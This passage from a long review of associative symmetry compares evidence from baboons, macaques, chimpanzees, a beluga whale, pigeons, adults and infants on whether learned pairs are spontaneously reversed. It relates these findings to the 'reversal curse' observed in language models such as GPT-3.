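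The effect was larger for the pair each baboon had learned better in training. On the first reversed trial with that pair, before any reward could have taught them the answer, 17 of the 20 baboons chose correctly. When the pairings were switched, the baboons needed about 280 trials with the same sample to return to 50%.

The figures for the better-learned pair probably exaggerate the link. The baboons may simply have liked the first shape of that pair. If they got 66% right with that pair and 54.1% right overall, they must have got only about 42% right with the other pair, so they touched the first shape of the better-learned pair about 58% of the time even when it was wrong. The scores for the switched pairings imply almost the same percentage.

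Chartier and Fagot considered this explanation and rejected it because the scores for the other pair did not differ significantly from chance. But with 20 animals, a modest preference could easily fail to reach significance. The averages across both pairs are more reliable evidence, because favouring one shape helps with one pair as much as it hurts with the other. These averages differ by 8.5 percentage points, which is statistically significant but small. A preference for one shape probably doesn't explain the first-trial result either. Baboons that touched the favoured shape 58% of the time, whatever the sample, would make 17 or more correct choices out of 20 about 1% of the time.

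No baboon reached the 80% criterion in its first reversed block, so the small average does not come from a few animals that fully reversed the pairs. Other researchers have proposed that links between stimuli became increasingly two-way during evolution and are nearly symmetric in humans. Chartier and Fagot argue instead that if a baboon can sometimes get from B to A, its memory contains the backward link, but the baboon has difficulty retrieving it. Retrieval may be difficult because both shapes had moved to new places on the screen and changed their order, so the baboons were facing partly new stimuli.

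They also offer a more general explanation, in which an animal stores both that A comes before B and, separately, that A and B go together. People seem to store both. Someone who has learned to say "good morning" knows that the words belong together but does not expect to hear "morning good". On this account, the baboons knew that the shapes went together, but their knowledge of the order interfered with inferring the reverse.

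The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does suggest why earlier experiments found nothing. An advantage of a few percentage points, averaged over 20 baboons, would have been undetectable in Sidman's two. But testing more animals does not guarantee a positive result. *Categorization does not promote symmetry in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (2016), an earlier study of the same species, found only one possible success among 20 animals.

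### Surprise in human and macaque brains

An animal might know the reverse of a pair but fail to act on it, perhaps because the task is confusing or because the animal has practiced the trained direction so much. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues, in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, therefore used a test that requires no choice. They looked for signs of surprise in brain activity, which they measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a method that detects changes in blood flow.

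In the first experiment, 31 adults and two macaques learned four pairs, each consisting of a picture and a made-up spoken word. The picture always came first in two pairs, and the word always came first in the other two. Because both orders were familiar, neither was surprising in itself. Training took three days, with 24 trials a day.

In the scanner, 70% of trials presented the learned pairs in the usual order, and 10% kept the order but mismatched the items. The remaining 20% reversed the order, half with correct pairs and half with mismatched ones. If the brain responds more strongly to mismatched pairs than to correct ones, it has registered the mismatch. Doing so when the order is reversed requires some link in the untrained direction. The reversed trials could not teach that link, since correct and mismatched pairs were equally common.

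The human brains reacted to mismatches in both directions. The response covered a wide network in both hemispheres, including language areas and others well outside them. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues found no region where the reaction differed significantly between the two directions.

The macaques showed no sign that they had learned the pairs after three days. After two more weeks and about 960 further trials with each pair, mismatches produced a brain response, mainly in visual areas, in the trained order but not in the reversed order. In some visual areas the difference between the two directions was itself significant, which is better evidence of an asymmetry than just failing to find a reverse effect.

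Spoken words may be poor stimuli for macaques, and the animals had little reason to pay attention. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the words with abstract black-and-white shapes and made the pictures predict a large or small reward. Three macaques, including one from the first experiment, now showed surprise after the initial three days, and the response extended into the frontal cortex. It still occurred only in the trained direction.

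Another 24 adults took the same test without the rewards, and their brains again responded in both directions. Afterwards, 21 of them rated how often they had seen various pairs. They judged the correct reversed pairs to be almost as familiar as the pairs in their usual order, and much more familiar than mismatched pairs, which had appeared just as rarely.

All the pictures and shapes appeared in the centre of the screen, so the macaques cannot have failed because a stimulus had moved, which was one of the problems that worried Sidman. The design only partly solves the problem of order. The macaques had seen some pictures come first and others come second, but each picture had either always come first or always come second. The GPT-3 experiment with invented people has the same weakness.

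The scans may also have missed a weak reversed association in the macaques, because only four were tested and the comparison was less sensitive in the reversed direction, where correct pairs were much rarer. The macaques lacked the human adults' years of experience learning words, letters and numbers. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues reply that infants of about five months have shown a similar reversal without that experience. The journal's editors called the human evidence solid and the macaque evidence necessarily incomplete, which seems right. The experiments show a large difference between adult humans and these four macaques, but they do not establish that the human brain is unique in this respect.

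Berglund and colleagues cite this research in an appendix to *The Reversal Curse*. This citation is one of the few direct links between research on animals and on language models.

### Chimpanzees and a beluga whale

Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than macaques are, but they have not done much better on symmetry tests. Colombo and Scarf describe an experiment in which one of three chimpanzees passed an unrewarded test. The chimpanzee that passed had seen identity pairs in training, but so had the two that failed.

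A chimpanzee in another study failed at first and passed only after practising several pairs in both directions. It then chose correctly 80% of the time with a new set (chance was 33%) but fell back to chance with the next, so any general rule it had learned did not last. Two chimpanzees with long training in a system of visual symbols also scored at chance. Ai, the most famous symbol-using chimpanzee, learned signs for numbers, colours and objects, but according to van Kerkoerle and colleagues, her trainers at first had to teach her each direction separately.

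A beluga whale called Nack has the most impressive scores. In *Spontaneous establishing of cross-modal stimulus equivalence in a beluga whale*, Murayama, Suzuki and colleagues (2017) showed him one of four objects and trained him to touch the board with the matching figure. He already knew the figures for a swimming fin and a mask. The new figures were ">" for a bucket and "O" for a boot. The test reversed the task, so an experimenter showed him one of the new figures and he chose between two objects. He chose the bucket on 80% of its trials and the boot on 83%, and was right on the first trial with each.

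Several controls support this result. Nack received no fish for reversed choices. The experimenter wore tinted goggles while a colleague watched for unintended cues. In training, the researchers offered Nack a correct figure beside an unfamiliar one to check that he was not just rejecting figures he knew to be wrong, and he chose correctly every time.

The reversed test had no such check, and elimination could explain the scores. Nack had already passed symmetry tests with the fin and the mask, so he knew these belonged to other figures. When either was paired with the bucket, he could have picked the bucket by rejecting the alternative. He would have had to guess only when the choice was between the bucket and the boot. If the three alternatives came up equally often, this strategy would make him right 83% of the time, almost exactly what he scored. Murayama and colleagues report one score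 for each figure, which does not separate the easy choices from the hard one.

Nack was also unusually experienced. He had learned to make a different call for each object and to choose the object when he heard its call, so he had practised both directions with the same four objects. Murayama and colleagues acknowledge that his earlier symmetry tests may have helped. At best, then, Nack resembles the sea lions in having reversed new pairs after practising with others.

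### A weak link compared with none

Comparing the baboons' 54% directly with GPT-3's 0% would be misleading, because a baboon guessing between two shapes would score about 50%, whereas a model that has to produce a name from memory can score 0%. The fairer comparison is with Berglund and colleagues' other measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the correct name and to a random wrong one.

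Even by that measure, GPT-3 had no detectable reverse link. With an effect as small as the baboons', it would favour the right answer for about 16 facts out of 30 instead of 15. That difference could easily go undetected in a single run, but nearly all the runs differed slightly in the opposite direction.

Berglund and colleagues did not try the other test used with the baboons, relearning. This test would train the model further on either the true reversals or reversals with switched pairings, and compare how fast it learned each. A model that could not answer any reverse questions might still learn the true reversals faster. The *Identity Bridge* analysis suggests it would not, at least for its simplified model, in which forward training stores no information about the reverse facts.

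The baboons' small advantage may come from replay in the hippocampus, a process with no equivalent in ordinary next-token prediction. During rest and learning, the hippocampus can replay a sequence of events in reverse as well as forwards. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the baboons learned the original pairings a little faster, and that the process may have expanded in humans to areas that deal with symbols. They do not draw the contrast with language models, and nobody has shown that replay caused the baboons' advantage.

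The animals' failure is in one respect more surprising than the models', because a symmetry test shows the animal the possible answers. A baboon that had learned only to go from A to B could pass without any link from B to A, by checking which A shape leads to the B it had just seen. Recent language models may answer multiple-choice questions in much the same way, but most of the monkeys and baboons scored close to chance.

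## How reliably do people infer the reverse?

Psychologists usually use people as the benchmark for animals, assuming that people pass symmetry tests easily. In *Associative symmetry* (2022), Chartier and Fagot questioned that assumption after surveying 37 human studies. By their count, only three demonstrated symmetry, and only one of those, with five participants, suggested that people form the reverse link spontaneously.

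### Hidden help in human experiments

According to Navarro and Wasserman's summary of the survey, most of the studies left the sample on the screen while the comparisons appeared. Someone who sees A and B side by side may just learn them as a pair, with no order to reverse, and can also look from B back to A. Many studies also gave instructions that suggested two-way pairing. For example, telling people to find the pictures that "go together" would invite them to ignore which came first. Chartier and Fagot's baboons had neither advantage, because the first shape vanished before the others appeared and nobody could explain the task to them.

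The survey shows that much of the evidence for human symmetry is weak, but it does not show that people fail without the help. Beurms, Traets and colleagues had already removed both kinds of help in *Symmetry and Stimulus Class Formation in Humans* (2017), which copied one of Urcuioli's pigeon experiments as closely as they could. Each of 24 students saw a pattern, then a blank screen for half a second, then another pattern in the same place. Pressing the space bar earned points if the two patterns belonged together and lost points if they did not. The only instruction was to use the points to learn when to press.

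Twenty of the 24 students learned the task, and 19 of them then reversed the pairs without being taught to. The other never pressed during the test. On average, the 24 students pressed on 6.0 of the eight trials that reversed a rewarded pair and on 0.5 of the eight that reversed an unrewarded one. In two more experiments, Beurms and colleagues changed the training so that it rewarded some mismatches, and 33 of the 35 people who learned the task still reversed the pairs.

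In all three experiments, however, training also rewarded people for matching some patterns with themselves, so they had seen those patterns in both positions. The results therefore do not show what people do after learning only to go from A to B. Chartier and Fagot cite one human study without this extra training, in which symmetry appeared in the first test trials.

People often infer the reverse relation in successive matching tasks. In *The go/no-go successive matching task and the emergence of arbitrary relational responding*, Ayres-Pereira and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 articles and found symmetry in 87.5% of the human participants and 41% of the animals. They also warned that procedural differences make it hard to compare species.

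### When symmetry leads to mistakes

An ordinary symmetry test has another weakness with human subjects. A person who has learned to go from A to B, and then sees the pair turned round, may guess that the experimenter wants the reverse. Navarro and Wasserman (2020), in *Bidirectional conditioning*, used a design in which reversing a pair can lead to the wrong answer.

The researchers taught people and pigeons to match pictures of objects (O) with abstract colour patterns (P). Each trial showed one picture in the centre and two options beside it. The pictures belonged to two networks. In the two-way network, the right choice for object O1 was pattern P1, and the right choice for P1 was O1. In the one-way network, the right choice for O5 was P5, but the right choice for P5 was a different object, O8, so anyone who learned to choose P5 for O5 and inferred the reverse would be wrong.

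The mistake can occur only when the tempting object is one of the two options, so the one-way network produces two kinds of trial:

- On a conflict trial, P5 appears with O8 and O5. The right answer is O8, but someone who has inferred the reverse of "O5, then P5" will be drawn to O5.
- On a no-conflict trial, P7 appears with O6 and O5. The right answer is O6. Training never rewarded any pairing of O5 with P7, so an inferred reverse does not get in the way.

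A subject that learns each direction separately should do equally well on both kinds of trial, because they have the same samples and correct answers and differ only in the wrong option. Every picture also appears equally often as the sample and as an option, which meets Sidman and Tailby's condition for a fair test.

In the 2020 experiment, 12 people learned the two-way network faster than the one-way network and did poorly on conflict trials. The four pigeons tested showed neither effect. This adds only a little to the evidence against symmetry in pigeons, because the sample was small and pigeons rarely show symmetry when they choose between two options side by side.

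The human result was open to two objections. The sample stayed on the screen with the options, as Chartier and Fagot had complained. Navarro and Wasserman also worried that people might have learned a general rule from the two-way network, that pictures come in pairs, and then applied it to the one-way network.

Their 2025 experiments dealt with both problems. They recruited 60 people online and gave each 480 trials with pictures that are hard to name. Twenty people learned one network of each kind. Another 20 learned two one-way networks, so no trial rewarded them for reversing a pair. The last 20 also learned two one-way networks, but the sample disappeared one second before the options appeared.

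| Training | Two-way trials | No-conflict trials | Conflict trials | People who did worse on conflict trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-way and one one-way network | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 19 of 20 |
| Two one-way networks | none | 0.71 | 0.54 | 19 of 20 |
| Two one-way networks, one-second delay | none | 0.75 | 0.58 | 18 of 20 |

*Proportion of correct choices in the 2025 experiments of Navarro and Wasserman. Guessing would give 0.50.*

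People who learned only one-way networks still inferred the reverse, even though doing so lowered their accuracy. They saw an error message each time they chose the object that the reverse inference suggested, and they could earn a $3 bonus for above-average accuracy. Their accuracy was still only 0.54 on conflict trials, compared with 0.71 on the others. Both figures are averages over all of training, including the early trials, when everyone was guessing.

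The median person scored 15 percentage points lower on conflict trials, with or without the one-second delay. This gap was wider, at 27 points, among people who had also learned a two-way network. Practice with two-way pairs may have strengthened their expectation that pairs reverse. However, two one-way networks are also harder to learn, and people who learned little had little chance to show a gap.

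These experiments answer most of Chartier and Fagot's criticism. Navarro and Wasserman do not claim to know why people so readily infer the reverse, but they suggest, among other possibilities, that the instructions may contribute. People were told that exactly one option was right on each trial, so someone who chose correctly could work out that the other option was wrong and learn more from each trial than a pigeon does. If this is the reason, adding more options should weaken symmetry.

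Other evidence suggests that symmetry inference in humans is fragile. *Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity* tested 165 adults in three experiments. It replicated the standard finding, but small changes to the usual procedure greatly weakened the evidence for symmetry, so a high score on one version of the task does not guarantee a high score on another. The summary of Chartier and Fagot's research project, *SymBa* (Laboratoire de Psychologie Cognitive, 2022), calls symmetry "far from being a hallmark of human cognition". That seems too strong, because nearly everyone in the later conflict trials reversed pairs against their own interest.

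The conflict design also cannot show that people have a link from P5 back to O5, because O5 is on the screen. Someone who remembers only that O5 leads to P5 might recognize the pair and choose O5. Language models may use the same shortcut on multiple-choice questions. A test that requires people to recall the answer without seeing any options would rule out this shortcut.

### Recalling word pairs backwards

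Memory researchers have given people such a test for decades. A person studies pairs of words, then sees one word from each pair and has to recall the other, which is much closer to what Berglund and colleagues asked of GPT-3. People can usually do this in either direction. Even Chartier and Fagot accept that the word-pair experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, taken together, are robust evidence that people form backward links.

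Kahana, in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), recounts that psychologists in the first half of the 20th century generally believed that forward links were stronger than backward ones. Their experiments often seemed to confirm this, but many used the anticipation method, in which a person sees A, tries to say B, and then sees B. In 1962, Asch and Ebenholtz objected that this method gives people practice at producing B but not A. A may then be harder to recall because the word itself comes to mind less readily, even if the link is equally strong in both directions.

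Later experiments supported the objection. When researchers made the two words in a pair equally easy to bring to mind, people recalled them about equally well in both directions. Murdock also found almost no difference between the two directions when he showed people short lists of word pairs without the anticipation method. This was true whether he tested people sooner or later, and whether they had seen a pair once or three times.

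Next-token prediction is much like the anticipation method, since the model reads A, predicts B and is corrected by the B that follows. Asch and Ebenholtz's objection also fits what Lampinen and colleagues saw in Gemini, which always chose names that had come last in its training sentences. But the objection cannot fully explain the reversal curse, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models extensively to produce the same first names as answers, and the models still failed.

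### One link or two?

Asch and Ebenholtz proposed that memory stores a pair as a single unit, and that either word can bring back the whole pair. On the rival view, memory stores one link from A to B and another from B to A, and the two can differ in strength. Equal recall in both directions fits both views, because two separate links could be equally strong on average.

Kahana uses simple mathematical models to make the difference precise. Each word is a list of numbers, or vector, written **a** or **b**, and memory is a grid of numbers, the matrix W. A model with two links stores every pair by adding two terms to the grid:

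W = Σ (γ₁ **b** **a**ᵀ + γ₂ **a** **b**ᵀ)

γ₁ and γ₂ are the strengths of the forward and backward links. Multiplying W by **a** gives roughly γ₁**b**, so the first word retrieves the second. Multiplying W by **b** gives roughly γ₂**a**. If γ₂ is zero, the model can recall forwards but not backwards. This is the case for the simplified language model in the *Identity Bridge* analysis after training on forward facts alone.

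A model with a single link adds (**a** + **b**)(**a** + **b**)ᵀ for each pair instead. Either word then retrieves **a** + **b**, the whole pair, and the model cannot store one direction without the other.

Kahana tested each pair twice to find out which model fits people better. If a pair has a single link, a person who can recall B from A should also be able to recall A from B. If it has two independent links, success in one direction should not predict success in the other.

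Fifteen students studied lists of 12 noun pairs, such as "journey" and "worship". Each pair stayed on the screen for two seconds, and the students read it aloud from left to right. Some pairs appeared once, others three or five times. On the first test, the students recalled 56.9% of the words in the forward direction and 56.5% in the backward direction. A second test repeated half of the pairs in the same direction and tested the other half in the opposite direction.

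Kahana measured how well the first result predicted the second with a statistic called Yule's Q:

Q = (RR × WW − RW × WR) / (RR × WW + RW × WR)

RR is the number of pairs that a student got right both times, WW is the number wrong both times, and RW and WR are the numbers right only the first time or only the second. Q is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It averaged 0.88 when both tests ran in the same direction and 0.91 when they ran in opposite directions. Reversing a pair did not make its recall less predictable, so Kahana favoured a single link, or at least two links whose strengths rise and fall together.

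Aenugu and Huber point out that differences between people and between word pairs can produce this result artificially. Someone with a good memory will do well on both tests, and so will anyone who gets an easy pair. Kahana calculated Q separately for each student, which removes the effect of a good memory but not the effect of easy pairs. Comparing the two values of Q helps, but both are so close to 1 that a difference between them would be hard to detect.

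The single link may also be limited to unrelated words. In *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory*, people studied 30 related and 30 unrelated pairs, then completed up to eight rounds of recall. For the related pairs, the forward and backward links could change separately. A Psychonomic Society article, *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"*, explains that people can strengthen one direction of such a pair more than the other.

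Kahana's students had some of the help that Chartier and Fagot object to. They saw both words at once, and after the first of six lists they knew that the tests would run in both directions. This help probably does not explain the whole result, since Kahana reports that recall was nearly equal in earlier experiments even when researchers took great care to have people study the two words one after the other.

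### What going backwards costs people

People are somewhat slower and less accurate at inferring the reverse of what they learned, but they seldom fail outright. Kahana notes that when experiments with word pairs find a difference between the directions, it is typically below 10%. In one of these experiments, by Wollen, Fox and Lowry (1970), people read pairs aloud at one per second. Partway through learning, those who always took backward tests remembered fewer words than those who always took forward tests.

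Waugh (1970) had people learn a list of pairs and then practise recalling them forwards 15 times. They got faster over the first five or six rounds, but slowed almost to their original speed when she switched them to backward recall. Waugh suggested that memory may be symmetrical, and that long practice speeds up only the direction a person has practised. Sidman's monkeys and Chartier and Fagot's baboons had far more one-sided practice than Waugh's subjects, which might have made a backward link harder for them to use.

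Backward recall is also worse when another answer competes with the right one. *Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* used lists in which every word was the cue in one pair and the answer in another, much like Navarro and Wasserman's one-way networks, so a list might contain both A–B and B–C. People were significantly worse at backward than forward recall, even though they had practised producing every word. The paper describes this as strong evidence against symmetry.

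But competition could produce the same result. A person trying to recall A from B also has to ignore C, the answer they have practised giving to B. In a 1966 experiment that Kahana describes, Horowitz, Norman and Day used similar lists but let people give two associations for each word, so A and C did not have to compete to be the one answer. For pairs in which both words had two roles, people did equally well in both directions.

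Nouns are better cues for adjectives than adjectives are for nouns, regardless of which was studied first. Kahana shows that even a model with a single link can produce such asymmetries, because a cue also retrieves its other associates. A word with five other associates is therefore a worse cue than a word with two. By this reasoning, Mary Lee Pfeiffer should be a better cue for Tom Cruise than he is for her, since he has far more associations. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, so this kind of interference does not explain its failure.

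Order matters more in longer sequences. In *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists*, Kahana and Caplan (2002) found that people recalled better forwards than backwards once they had to learn three words in a row instead of two. When people recall a list in any order they like, they are about twice as likely to go from one word to the next as to the one before. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 almost never supplied the preceding sentence, and it supplied the following one about 80 times as often. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the asymmetry was far larger in GPT-4 than in people.

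## Does symmetric inference need language?

People who learn that A goes with B usually infer that B goes with A, and other animals usually do not. People are also the only animals with language, so the two facts may be connected. Language might give people the ability to infer the reverse, or that ability might let them learn language. Language and the ability could also both come from a childhood spent matching words to things and things to words. Behavioural psychologists have defended versions of all three views.

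### Three theories

In his later work, Murray Sidman proposed that rewarding a subject for choosing B after A directly leads the subject to treat A and B as interchangeable, unless something in the procedure prevents it. He considered this equivalence basic and did not try to derive it from anything simpler. On his view, a child can learn that a word stands for a thing because she already treats paired stimuli as equivalent, so equivalence may make language possible.

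Sidman's own monkeys and baboons count against the theory, because they earned plenty of rewards and showed no symmetry. He blamed the procedure, and the pigeons that passed symmetry tests after a change in training suggest he was partly right. But this explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can blame the procedure for any failure.

In *On the Origins of Naming and Other Symbolic Behavior* (1996), Horne and Lowe argued that language comes before symmetric inference. They described how a toddler learns a name such as "shoe". She first learns to look at the shoe or fetch it when her parents say the word. She also learns to repeat the word. When she says "shoe" while looking at the shoe, she hears herself, which makes her look at the shoe again. The word now leads her to the shoe and the shoe leads her to the word, because she is both speaker and listener.

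According to Horne and Lowe, older children and adults already have this naming skill when they come to the laboratory. They may give both members of a pair the same name, or join two names in a phrase such as "line green" and repeat it to themselves. When the test begins with the green patch, the phrase reminds them of the line. On their account, people pass equivalence tests by naming, so a subject who cannot name should fail.

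The psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues developed a third account, relational frame theory, in which reversing is a skill that people learn from many examples. A parent asks "Where's the ball?" and praises the child for finding it. At other times the parent holds up the ball, asks what it is, and praises the child for saying "ball". After practising enough words in both directions, the child picks up the general pattern and can reverse a new word taught in only one direction.

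In this theory, what a person infers depends on a cue, such as the word "same" or "opposite". For example, if A is the opposite of both B and C, then B and C are the same (Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse, 2025, *Arbitrarily Applicable Same/Opposite Relational Responding with NARS*). Likewise, if A is larger than B, then B is smaller than A. A child has to learn the inverse of each relation, and symmetric relations are the simplest case. This theory fits facts about parents and directors better than a theory of interchangeable stimuli.

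Johansson and colleagues built the theory into NARS, a reasoning program that learns from experience and cannot use English. They first taught it "same" and "opposite" with one group of stimuli, X, Y and Z, rewarding it for matching X to Y, Y to X, Y to Z and X to Z. They then taught it only A–B and A–C pairs with new stimuli, and tested B with C without reward. The program chose correctly on every trial, where guessing would give 50%.

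This shows that practice in both directions with some pairs can be enough for the right kind of program to make symmetric inferences. We can infer little from it about how children learn, because the programmers had given NARS a formal language with variables, in which it could state a rule about any two stimuli. Pigeons may have no such language.

The three theories disagree most clearly about subjects who cannot speak. Horne and Lowe would expect them to fail symmetry tests, Sidman would expect them to pass if the procedure is right, and Hayes would expect their results to depend on how much practice they have had. Pigeons and sea lions, which cannot have named anything, have passed after suitable preparation, so naming cannot be the only way to pass. Horne and Lowe could still be right that people pass by naming.

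### Reversing without speech

The best-known study of children without language is *Equivalence class formation in language-able and language-disabled children* (1986), by Devany, Hayes and Nelson. They compared three groups of four children: typically developing children, children with intellectual disabilities who used speech or signs spontaneously, and children with intellectual disabilities who did not. The groups had similar mental ages.

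Each child learned to choose *b* and *c* when shown *a*, and learned the same arrangement with a second set of pictures. In the test, the child had to match *b* with *c*, which had never appeared together. As in Sidman's reading lesson, this requires symmetry to get from *b* back to *a* and transitivity to go on to *c*. All eight children with language passed and all four without it failed.

The result is striking for such a small study, but it has more than one explanation. Children who do not speak or sign often have other difficulties, such as with attention or memory, and mental-age tests measure them poorly because many of the questions depend on language. Matching the groups on mental age therefore does not make them equal in general ability. The combined test also does not show whether the four children lacked symmetry or transitivity.

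Even without these problems, the study's results would fit all three theories. If Horne and Lowe are right, the four children failed because they could not name the pictures. If Sidman is right, they may have had trouble learning language because they did not form equivalences. If Hayes is right, a child who rarely talks with people has missed the practice that teaches the skill.

Later results weaken the link with speech. Carr, Wilkinson and colleagues (2000), in *Equivalence classes in individuals with minimal verbal repertoires*, tested five people with severe intellectual disabilities who had very little speech, and four passed. One of the two studies included tests of symmetry alone. In it, three people who had learned to choose a picture when shown a printed letter or a meaningless form could also choose the letter or form when shown the picture. Their success is evidence against the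 idea that a person has to speak to reverse a pair. But they had also learned to match pictures to spoken words, so understanding speech may still have helped.

*Naming and Categorization in Young Children* (Horne, Hughes and Lowe, 2006) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers taught 14 children aged one to four to pick out wooden shapes when they heard "zog" or "vek". Ten of the children could then say the right word when shown a shape, without being taught to. The researchers next taught the children to clap for one "zog" and wave for one "vek". Only the ten who could name the shapes extended these gestures to other shapes with the same name. When three of the other four learned to say the names, they extended the gestures too.

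This is better evidence than a comparison of children with and without language, because the researchers added the naming and saw the change. But the task was sorting shapes into groups, where a shared name obviously helps, so the result does not show that a child needs names to go from B back to A. The experiment also shows that young children who can go from a word to its shape cannot always go from the shape to the word. Four of the 14 could not.

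Testing adults is a problem because nobody can stop them from using language. Chartier and Rey (2020), in *Is symmetry inference an essential component of language?*, argue that people readily name what they are shown, and that repeating the names in inner speech can turn a one-way pair into a two-way one. Navarro and Wasserman used pictures that are hard to name and still found symmetry in nearly all participants, but the participants could still have made up names for them.

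Brain scans offer a partial answer. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle and colleagues used a separate task to locate each person's language and arithmetic areas, then checked how these areas responded to mismatched pairs. Two language areas responded to pairs that included spoken words, but not to pairs that included abstract shapes instead. The other areas, including those for arithmetic, responded to both, and none of the areas distinguished between the trained direction and the reverse.

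Van Kerkoerle and colleagues conclude that several partly separate networks handle symbols, and that language does not drive all of them. The scans make it less likely that people reverse pairs of shapes by silently describing them, but don't rule it out, since the response to shapes was weaker overall and involved several language areas.

### Infants

Testing children too young to talk is the most direct way to test the naming theory. In *Symbolic labeling in 5-month-old human infants*, Kabdebon and Dehaene-Lambertz (2019) recorded EEG from 150 infants in three experiments. The infants heard three-syllable nonsense words whose syllable pattern predicted the picture that followed. For example, words like "lotilo", with the same first and last syllable, might come before a picture of a lion, and words like "babagu" before a fish. The infants' brains responded differently when a new word was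 followed by the wrong picture, which showed that they had learned the rule.

In the third experiment, 34 infants learned the pairs with the word before the label, then met them in reverse. Their brain responses again differed between correct and mismatched pairs. Kabdebon and Dehaene-Lambertz took this as evidence that infants spontaneously infer the reverse pairing, and that this ability is a building block of human thought and language.

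Chartier and Rey found a serious flaw in the training, which paired two word patterns, P and Q, with the labels X and Y. The infants heard P and X alternate (P X P X P X) until each had appeared 12 times, and then heard Q and Y in the same way. Each label came 980 milliseconds after its word, but the next word came only 733 milliseconds after the label. The infants could therefore notice the reverse order, label then word, about as easily as the intended order, and it occurred 11 times in each run.

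A short block in random order then added, on average, about three correct reversals and three mismatched ones for each label. By the test, the infants had met each correct reversal about 14 times and each mismatched one about three times. They did not need to infer anything, because the training had shown them both directions. A pair of blinking eyes on the screen separated the trials, but infants are very sensitive to the order of events, and Chartier and Rey doubt that the eyes kept them from noticing the reversals.

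The objection seems decisive against this experiment, but it does not show that infants cannot reverse associations. The same laboratory has since reported two more studies in a conference abstract, *Investigating bidirectionality of associations in young infants* (Ekramnia and Dehaene, 2019). In one, 50 infants aged four and a half months learned a word for birds and a word for vehicles. Half always heard the word before seeing the picture, and the other half always saw the picture first. In the other, 54 infants watched training videos at home on three consecutive days and learned four pairs, two in each order. In both studies, the infants' brains responded to mismatches in the trained direction and in the reverse.

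The objection may not apply to these studies. The home videos came from a project that compared infants with adults and macaques. In the version for adults and macaques, van Kerkoerle and colleagues left 3 to 4.75 seconds between pairs. If the infants' videos had the same gaps, the pairs were much further apart than in the 2019 experiment. The videos still repeated each pair six times before moving on, but the macaques saw the same runs, and many more trials, and showed no sign of a reverse link.

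However, an infant's brain could show surprise at a reversed pair even if she cannot get from B to A. Suppose she has learned only that the word leads to the picture. On a reversed trial she sees a picture and then hears the word. The word makes her think of its usual picture, and if that differs from the one she just saw, she may notice the mismatch without having any link from the picture to the word. This check takes time, so the early response that Ekramnia and Dehaene report, in addition to a late one, counts somewhat against this explanation. Their abstract gives no effect sizes, and no other laboratory seems to have repeated the work.

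Infants of this age also have some experience with language. *Can you see what I am talking about?* reviews studies in which hearing words, but not tones, helped infants of three to four months group objects into categories. If five-month-olds can reverse a pair, they do it without naming in Horne and Lowe's sense, but after months of hearing language. Relational frame theory would then have to explain how they had so much rewarded practice so early.

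### A useful mistake

Mutsumi Imai, a psychologist who studies how children learn words, regards the tendency to reverse learned associations as a reasoning bias. In *The contingency symmetry bias (affirming the consequent fallacy)*, Imai, Murai and colleagues (2021) compared eight-month-old infants with adult chimpanzees and reported that only the infants reversed what they had learned.

Comparing the two species fairly was difficult because animal experiments usually need many rewarded choices, which infants cannot make. An early report on the project in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, describes a 2010 pilot experiment that used no rewards. Infants of eight and 14 months watched scenes in which a particular object predicted a particular movement. Infants normally look longer at surprising events than at ones they have come to expect, so the researchers could measure learning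 by how long the infants looked.

Many infants in the pilot found the moving scenes so interesting that they never got used to them. Only those who did get used to them showed signs of symmetry. This would be expected if the others had not learned the forward direction, but it also means that the positive result came from a selected group. The researchers planned to change the scenes for the next stage.

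A follow-up, *The contingency symmetry bias as a foundation of word learning* (2022), reports the same bias in eight-month-olds on a matching-to-sample task. It describes them as not yet actively learning words, though infants already understand a few common words at around that age. The two results support each other, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. A gap between human infants and adult chimpanzees could also reflect differences in age or in interest in what appears on a screen.

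The "fallacy" in the title is the logical error of concluding that it must have rained because the street is wet. In *Symmetry in Reasoning, and Reasoning in Symmetry*, Hattori gives another example in which a friend promises to phone if he passes an exam. When he phones, many people would congratulate him at once, although he might be calling about something else.

The conclusion is often a good bet all the same. By Bayes' rule,

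P(passed | call) = P(call | passed) × P(passed) / P(call)

Suppose the friend has a 50% chance of passing and will certainly phone if he does. If there is only a 10% chance that he would phone after failing, a call makes it 91% likely that he has passed. If that chance is 80% because he phones most days, a call makes it only 56% likely. Inferring A from B becomes less reliable the more often other causes produce B without A.

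Words suit symmetric inference because a common word usually refers to one kind of thing, and that kind of thing usually has one common name. A talk abstract from the Japanese research institute RIKEN (2026) goes further, claiming that children could not learn the meanings of words without a bias toward such inference. It calls this bias a rudimentary form of abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to whatever would explain it.

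Chartier and Rey point out that parents repeatedly name an object while showing it, which teaches the child to go from object to name and from name to object without any inference. They also argue that ignoring order can be harmful, because causes come before their effects and an animal that treated the two as interchangeable would make mistakes. It is therefore unsurprising that baboons fail to reverse what they learn, and odd that people do it so readily. Perhaps using words in both directions teaches people the habit.

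Infants sometimes reverse a learned link in tasks that don't involve words. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes an experiment in which infants of 9, 12 and 18 months could produce a sound by touching a panel. Another sound played regardless of what they did. Later, infants of all three ages touched the panel sooner after hearing the sound they had controlled than after hearing the other, so they had linked the sound back to the action that produced it. This shows that infants have reasons to link events in both directions before they start to talk. However, the experiment did not test symmetry with arbitrary pairs, and working back from a result to the action that causes it is useful to any animal.

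### Language without reversal

Language models show that knowing a language is not enough for symmetric inference. GPT-3 wrote fluent English and could use both "mother" and "son" correctly, but it could almost never reverse the invented facts it learned through finetuning.

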